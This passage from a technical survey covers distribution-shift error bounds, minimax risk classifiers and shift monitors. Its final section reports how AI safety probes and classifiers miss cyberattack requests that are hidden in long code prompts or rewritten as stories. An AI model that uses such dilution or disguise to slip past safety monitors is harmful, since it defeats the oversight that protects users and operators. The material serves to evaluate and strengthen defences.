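for some symmetric matrix $X$ without negative eigenvalues. Similar conditions exist for intervals and half-lines. Optimising over such matrices is called semidefinite programming, and efficient algorithms for it exist. *A Conic Programming Approach to Generalized Tchebycheff Inequalities* (2002) extends the method from probabilities to averages of piecewise polynomials, such as a cost that grows with the distance beyond the threshold.

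Suppose the first moments of the score match those of a standard normal distribution and the threshold is at 3. The largest possible error falls from 0.1 with two moments to 0.010 with six and 0.0075 with eight. With eight moments, the bound is still more than five times the error under the normal distribution.

With many features, the exact problem becomes intractable. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that it is NP-hard when the list includes moments of order 3 or higher. It is NP-hard even for order 2 if the features cannot be negative, as with word frequencies. Jean Lasserre developed a sequence of semidefinite programs that each give a valid bound without solving the exact problem. The bounds tighten as the programs grow, but the programs also grow quickly with the number of features. For moments up to order 4, the basic matrix has 66 rows with ten features and about 1.28 million with the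 1,600 review features. For a linear classifier, using only the moments of its score takes much less computation but ignores everything else about the features.

### Minimax risk classifiers

The diabetes error limit of 68.8 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent that a coin toss guarantees for two classes. The minimax probability machine cannot classify at random because it considers only linear boundaries. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, allow every classification rule, including random ones, and call the one with the lowest worst-case error a minimax risk classifier.

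Their method starts from a list of functions $\Phi_i(x,y)$ of an input and its label. A typical one equals a feature of $x$ if the label is $y=1$ and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i$ be the average of $\Phi_i$ in the labelled sample and $b_i$ a tolerance for its error. The uncertainty set contains all joint distributions $P$ of inputs and labels with

$$|E_P\Phi_i-a_i|\le b_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Write $h(y|x)$ for the probability that a rule gives input $x$ the label $y$. Suppose some weights $w$ and a constant $c$ satisfy $h(y|x)\ge w\cdot\Phi(x,y)-c$ for all $x$ and $y$. Then for every $P$ in the set, the risk is

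$$1-E_Ph(y|x)\;\le\;1+c-w\cdot E_P\Phi\;\le\;1+c-w\cdot a+\sum_i b_i|w_i|.$$

The probabilities $h(y|x)$ sum to 1 for each input, so a suitable rule exists exactly when the positive parts of $w\cdot\Phi(x,y)-c$, summed over the labels, total at most 1 for every input. With two labels, this amounts to three linear inequalities per input. Minimising the right-hand side under these inequalities is a linear program, and its solution gives both the rule and the bound on its risk. Mazuelas and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory to prove that no other rule has a smaller worst-case risk. Marshall and Olkin (1961) had already linked moment bounds to games in *Game Theoretic Proof That Chebyshev Inequalities Are Sharp*.

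A case with one moment can be solved by hand. Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and 1, let the labels be $-1$ and 1, and suppose the average of $xy$ is 0.8. The rule that outputs 1 with probability $(1+x)/2$ errs with probability $(1-xy)/2$, so its risk is 0.1 for every distribution in the set. No rule has a lower worst-case risk, because $x$ might always be $-1$ or 1 and equal the label 90 per cent of the time. The deterministic rule that outputs the sign of $x$ has a worst-case risk of 0.2, since a fifth of the inputs might lie just on the wrong side of 0 and the rest at $-1$ or 1 on the correct side.

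Tolerances account for the error from using a finite sample. With 1,000 labelled inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 0.086 at 95 per cent confidence, which raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.143. The guarantee holds for every rule at once, so it doesn't depend on a VC dimension.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

The linear programs can also give a lower bound on the risk. The 2020 experiments used up to about 200 averages, each measuring how often a given label occurs with a feature below some threshold. The table compares the bounds with the error in cross-validation, where each part of the data in turn serves as the test set.

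| Data | Lower bound | Error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Survival after breast surgery | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Liver disease | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Types of glass | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

For diabetes, the upper bound is 0.28, compared with 0.688 for the linear minimax probability machine, although the two classifiers are about equally accurate. Much of this improvement comes from using more averages.

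However, the table's bounds are not 95 per cent guarantees. They used tolerances of $0.25/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, covering about 200 such averages at once with 95 per cent confidence requires about $2.1/\sqrt n$, more than eight times as much. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) recommends narrow tolerances for training and wide ones for a guarantee, and reports that the guarantees remained informative on two data sets with 1,000 training examples. With narrow tolerances, the upper bound and the error differed by about 0.05 for random rules and 0.1 for deterministic ones.

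Recent work makes the method easier to use with large models. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) addresses the amount of computation that training requires. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) builds on the same framework and gives the last hidden layer of a neural network as one possible source of features. If the network learned those features from the same examples, the tolerances must be wider, because the features were not fixed in advance.

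### Covariate shift with two sets of weights

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, adapt the method to a target without labels. They assume covariate shift and use the target inputs to fix the input distribution in the uncertainty set.

Knowing the input distribution can tighten the bound. In the one-moment case, suppose the average of $xy$ is 0.4. The bound is 0.30 if the distribution of $x$ is unknown, but 0.22 if $x$ is known to be uniform on $[-1,1]$, because most inputs can then no longer lie at the extremes.

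The averages that involve labels still have to come from the source. Weighting each source example by $q/p$ would correct for the shift, but a few examples with huge weights can make the estimates very noisy. Segovia-Martín and colleagues cap the source weight $\beta$ at a constant $C$ and compensate with a weight $\alpha$ on target inputs:

$$\beta(x)=\min\Big(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},\,C\Big),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\Big(C\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\,1\Big).$$

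Since $\alpha q=\beta p$ everywhere, the average of $\beta\Phi$ over the source equals the average of $\alpha\Phi$ over the target. If the largest ratio is 10 and $C$ is 2, the error bound for the estimated averages is the same as it would be with 25 times as many source examples and no cap, but the classifier becomes less confident about target inputs that are rare in the source.

In regions where the source distribution has no inputs, $\alpha$ is 0 and the classifier guesses. If a fifth of the target distribution lies in such regions and there are two labels, the bound is at least 0.1.

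In practice the densities are unknown, so the algorithm chooses both sets of weights to make the weighted samples agree in a kernel's features. This again matches moments, but by reweighting examples instead of training a network. In 17 of 21 comparisons on real data, at least one of the two versions of the method had the lowest error or tied for it. The largest gains were on newsgroup messages from different periods, where the error was 11 to 22 per cent, compared with 34 to 41 per cent when only the source had weights. The main table of results does not include an unweighted classifier, so readers cannot tell from it how much of this gain comes from adapting to the shift.

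The algorithm also sets the tolerances as small as possible without making the uncertainty set empty. This works well for training, but it makes the risk bound only approximate, even if covariate shift holds.

### What unlabelled target data cannot supply

All these bounds depend on averages that involve labels. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* states the guarantee for when the uncertainty set contains the distribution of the training samples, which here is the source. Unlabelled target inputs cannot rule out a reversal of every label, which would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 in the one-moment case. The bounds that need entropy and smoothness have the same limitation, which they account for with the unknown term $\lambda^*$.

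We therefore have to assume some link between source and target labels, such as covariate shift. We could instead assume that each class's moments stay the same while its share changes, as under label shift. The Chebyshev bound for each class then also holds on the target.

If we assume a limit on how far the moments drift, we can also bound the error after the drift. Suppose $d$ is 3 in the source, and in the target the class mean may move up to half a standard deviation towards the threshold while the standard deviation grows by up to 20 per cent. Then $d$ is still at least $2.5/1.2$, or about 2.08, so the error is at most 0.19. In the one-moment case, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 if the average of $xy$ falls by 0.2.

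Unlabelled target inputs can sometimes refute such an assumption. Suppose the two source classes have mean scores of $-3$ and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean score in the target is 0. If the class moments have not changed, half of the target inputs belong to each class and the target scores have a variance of 10. An observed variance of 6 would show that the class moments have changed. A variance of 10 would fit the assumption but not prove it.

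## What matched moments say about a deployed model

If each class has the same mean and covariance in the target as in the source, the Chebyshev bound limits the error of a linear classifier. But a neural network can also use structure that means and covariances don't capture, and this structure may differ in the target. Experiments on image classifiers show how much a network relies on such structure and when in training this reliance begins.

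### Networks tested on copies of their training data

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on synthetic ones. One test gives a class the moments of another class and changes as little else as possible. To give pictures of airplanes the mean $\mu_Q$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_Q$ of trucks, they apply the map

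$$x\mapsto A(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q,\qquad A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2},$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\Sigma_P$ belong to the airplanes. This map comes from the theory of optimal transport. Of all maps that produce the new mean and covariance, it has the smallest average squared change to the images. If a network uses only the first two moments, it should call the edited airplanes trucks. A simpler edit adjusts each pixel separately to its distribution in the other class. A Pekinese dog edited in this way to match goldfish is still recognisably a dog, but its fur turns reddish.

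The other test keeps a class's low-order moments and removes everything else. Belrose and colleagues drew images from the maximum-entropy density for the class's mean and covariance matrix, which is normal if pixel values can be any real number. They also made a version restricted to valid pixel values, and one that draws each pixel independently from that pixel's distribution in the class.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a set of handwritten digits, a set of clothing pictures, a set of photographed house numbers, and a new set of 200,000 larger photographs. The main networks were ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, each in five sizes, trained for 65,536 steps.

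On CIFAR-10, the networks assigned the edited images to the new class far more often than the chance rate of 10 per cent. After 1,024 steps, ConvNeXt did so for over 40 per cent of the images with edited means and covariances. The simpler edit worked from about step 16 to step 4,096, and its effect peaked at step 512. On the maximum-entropy images, accuracy also rose and then fell, often to below chance by the end of training. It peaked earlier and lower for images with independent pixels than for those that also matched the covariances. Network size made little difference.

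Accuracy fell slightly for digits and clothing, where images drawn from the first two moments already look realistic. For house numbers, no network ever beat chance on images with independent pixels, perhaps because colours and fonts vary so much.

A Taylor expansion suggests why low orders come first. If the loss $L$ is smooth enough, its average over a class with mean $\mu$ is

$$E[L(x)]=\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial^\alpha L(\mu)}{\alpha!}\,E\big[(x-\mu)^\alpha\big],$$

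where each $\alpha$ lists the powers of the coordinates in one monomial. Two versions of a class that share their moments up to order $m$ can differ in average loss only through the terms above order $m$. Belrose and colleagues argue that the factorials keep these terms small at first, and that training later increases them, roughly in order. This is a motivation, not a proof. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes the simplest case, from earlier work by Refinetti and colleagues: a single artificial neuron first separates the class means, then rotates its boundary to account for the covariances, and only later uses higher orders.

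The experiments also indicate how large the entropy gap can be for images. Suppose a fully trained network correctly classifies 90 per cent of real images and 10 per cent of maximum-entropy ones. Then the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over the classes, is at least 0.8, and by Pinsker's inequality the average entropy gap is at least 1.28 nats. The risk bound based on this gap is already vacuous at a gap of 0.5 nats, even though the two distributions match in all covariances between pixels.

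### The same order in text

The moments of text are the frequencies of word combinations. With a vocabulary of "apple" and "pear", we can write "apple apple pear" as the vector $(1,0,1,0,0,1)$, with two entries per position. A product of entries is 1 only if certain words appear at certain positions, so its expected value is the probability of that combination. Belrose and colleagues prove that if two distributions of texts have equal frequencies for all combinations of up to $k$ words, they also have equal moments up to order $k$ after a language model turns the words into vectors.

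They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The second fall seems to have a different cause. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improve as the text goes on, which suggests that it infers the pattern from the text itself.

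Later work found a similar order elsewhere. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks trained to remove noise from images learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits images into waves and finds that classifiers first use the waves' amplitudes, which carry the information about correlations between pairs of pixels, and later use their phases, or positions.

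*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) edited training images so that all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance matrix. In some cases, the editing added information about the labels to higher-order statistics, and networks still learned to tell the classes apart by using it after many passes through the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, cites evidence that language models form a small subnetwork for word pairs early on. It also cautions that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature tend to be low-order.

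Matching input moments are weak evidence that a deployed network is accurate. Moments of the last layer's features are more informative, because only a linear classifier comes after them.

### What an operator can check

The table lists the main assumptions of the entropy and smoothness bound, and whether unlabelled inputs from deployment can settle them.

| Assumption | Can unlabelled inputs settle it? |
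|---|---|
| Enough inputs | Yes, if they are independent |
| Close moments | Yes, up to sampling error |
| Small entropy gap | They can refute it but not confirm it |
| Smooth density | They can refute it but not confirm it |
| Unchanged labelling rule | No |
| Small joint error $\lambda^*$ | No |

Logged inputs are often not independent: five thousand reviews from 50 prolific customers contain less information than the same number from different people. The moment check is easy to run, but with the published constants, even samples from identical distributions fail it.

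Smoothness is easy to rule out for word frequencies, since most of them are exactly zero, but it is much harder to confirm. Suppose a feature is uniform on $[0,1]$ except for a gap of width 0.0001 where its density is zero. The gap violates the condition, but even if the feature were uniform on all of $[0,1]$, a sample of 5,000 inputs would have a 61 per cent chance of containing none where the gap is.

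No test on unlabelled inputs can show that the labelling rule is unchanged. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the consequences for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not, comparing input densities gave no information for a correction. With 2,000 probes, monitoring detected a 2.5 per cent change of this kind only 11.3 per cent of the time. After a 5 per cent change, new labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half as many requests.

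### Moments as an alarm

An operator can also use moments without any guarantee, as an alarm that prompts someone to investigate. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such alarms on images of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class or altered images to provoke errors. They reduced each image to a few numbers and tested whether source and target differed. One test used the MMD, the kernel-based distance, and the other applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each number separately, with a correction for multiple tests. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

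| Test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, on the classifier's output probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD, on features from an untrained network | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| MMD, on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |

Small shifts were the hardest to detect. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected only 54 per cent of them with 10,000 images, but 82 per cent of large shifts with 100 images. With 1,000 images, the better MMD test detected only 40 per cent of the shifts that consisted of images altered to cause errors.

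Some of the detected shifts were harmless. When the source showed objects from one side and the target from the other, the tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also distinguished the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the target inputs that look least like the source and checking the classifier's accuracy on them.

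In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared monitors more broadly, using models that classify rows of a table, including rows of features computed from images and texts. They tested seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and seven that did not. Each monitor saw batches of 128 inputs and had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on unshifted data. The table shows their average results for five of the monitors.

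| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Entropy of the predictions | 96 per cent | 58 per cent |
| CALD, with the TabICL model | 95 per cent | 43 per cent |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the source means, relative to the source covariances. On one set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, but a monitor based on this distance raised an alarm for only 18 per cent of batches. On census data on income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but a monitor based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised an alarm every time.

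CALD, developed by Nguyen and colleagues, is a variant of the Detectron that briefly retrains only the model's final layers. If the new batch is unlike the source, these layers can be trained to contradict the model's earlier predictions on the batch while still fitting some labelled source examples well. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss on those examples is unusually low. The comparison somewhat favours CALD because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate using known shifted data, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

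No monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Under covariate shift with definite labels, the risk is the probability of the set $M$ of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a monitor cannot locate $M$ without labels. If $M$ holds 5 per cent of source inputs and another 5 per cent move into it, the error doubles, though the total variation distance may be only 0.05. A much larger shift that stays outside $M$ leaves the error unchanged.

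Real traffic causes further false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor on the scores of four classifiers that flag harmful text. The monitor detected 86.8 per cent of the constructed shifts after about 40 steps on average. On mixed production traffic, however, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the operator recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. These figures are for detecting changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy.

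Other monitors track performance more directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the risk has risen too far above the source risk. *WATCH* (2025) runs one monitor on inputs alone and another that also responds to changes in how labels depend on inputs. If only the second raises an alarm, the labelling rule has probably changed.

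### Bounds computed for neural networks

Few researchers who derive adaptation bounds compute their values. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveyed 25 bounds and found that none had been fully evaluated in its original paper. Most of the bounds contain $\lambda^*$ or a similar term that requires target labels, and many require a search over all classifiers in the class, which is infeasible for neural networks.

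Four bounds were computed on two tasks, one with digits and one with chest X-rays. Both tasks were built so that covariate shift held and the source covered the whole target, with no input more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. Even under these favourable conditions, every bound on the error was above 1 at first.

The bounds became useful only with PAC-Bayes with data-dependent priors, a technique that bounds the average risk of networks whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones. The margin grows with the divergence between this distribution of weights and a prior distribution chosen without the data used to compute the bound. Training briefly on a separate part of the data gives a prior close to the final weights, which keeps the margin small. The tightest bound that needed no target labels weighted each source example by $q/p$. Breitholtz and Johansson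 assumed that this ratio was known exactly, which is optimistic for images.

The bound closest to moment matching adds the MMD between source and target inputs to the source risk. In the digit task, this distance was large and made up most of the bound early in training. Training the classifier cannot reduce the distance, because it depends only on the inputs. The bound also assumes that the expected loss varies smoothly from input to input, which is hard to check and doubtful near a decision boundary. Its advantage is that it does not formally require the source to cover the target.

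Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained useful values by making a different assumption. As in Rejectron, a second classifier $h$, here called the critic, learns to agree with the deployed classifier $f$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. With $k_p$ source and $k_q$ target inputs, and hats for sample averages, their bound is

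$$E_q|f-l_q|\le\hat E_p|f-l_p|+\hat E_q|f-h|-\hat E_p|f-h|+\sqrt{\frac{(k_p+4k_q)\log(1/\delta)}{2k_pk_q}}.$$

With 5,000 source inputs, 5,000 target inputs and $\delta=0.05$, the last term of the bound is 0.039. The bound requires that the error of $f$ rise from source to target by no more than it would if the critic were the true labelling rule. Across many image benchmarks, the bound held in nearly every case and remained informative even when accuracy fell by up to 70 per cent.

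This assumption is almost the same as the bound itself, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. The earlier example with four quadrants shows how it can fail. If the critic takes both coordinates as input, it can agree with a classifier based on $x_1$ on every source input and give the opposite label on every target input, so the bound correctly allows an error of 1. If the network has kept only $x_1$, no critic can distinguish source from target, and the bound is close to 0 while the true error is 1.

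*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the usual objectives for training a critic may miss the best one even with unlimited data. A weaker critic gives a smaller error bound, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

### Safety classifiers that failed under shift

Google DeepMind uses small classifiers called probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes the internal activations of the language model Gemini as input, which requires far less compute than running a second model on each prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested with attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code.

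| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 per cent | 99.1 per cent |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 per cent | 87.9 per cent |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6 per cent | 3.0 per cent |

The evidence here suggests that the two input distributions were not close, contrary to the assumption. The labelling rule did not change, because an attack remains an attack when someone surrounds it with code. The third probe has the same form as the second and does well on both kinds of prompt, with few false alarms on ordinary traffic, so $\lambda^*$ was not the main problem either.

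The linear probe uses only the average of the activations over the tokens of one prompt, which is a first moment. A request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 gets about 0.1 per cent of the weight in that average. The fourth probe avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches separately, and it does not need long training prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. The results informed the probes that Google DeepMind then deployed.

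Errors on rewritten attacks are harder to diagnose. When another model disguised short attacks as stories, the fourth probe missed 42.5 per cent of them. Only two of the 16 classifiers in the comparison missed less than a fifth, and both flagged over 70 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The input distribution had clearly shifted, but perhaps no classifier of these kinds does well on both the original and the disguised prompts, in which case $\lambda^*$ is large too.

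An operator can also cause a shift by updating the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied safety classifiers that read embeddings, the vectors into which a language model turns a text, and added drift to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifiers failed sharply at a drift of 1 to 2 per cent, and at the largest drift only 36 per cent of their high-confidence predictions were correct. The texts and their correct labels stayed the same, but the classifiers receive only the embeddings. The drift moved these and may also have changed their relation to the labels, and the results do not separate the two effects. The study recommends retraining such classifiers after every model update and checking them on freshly labelled examples.
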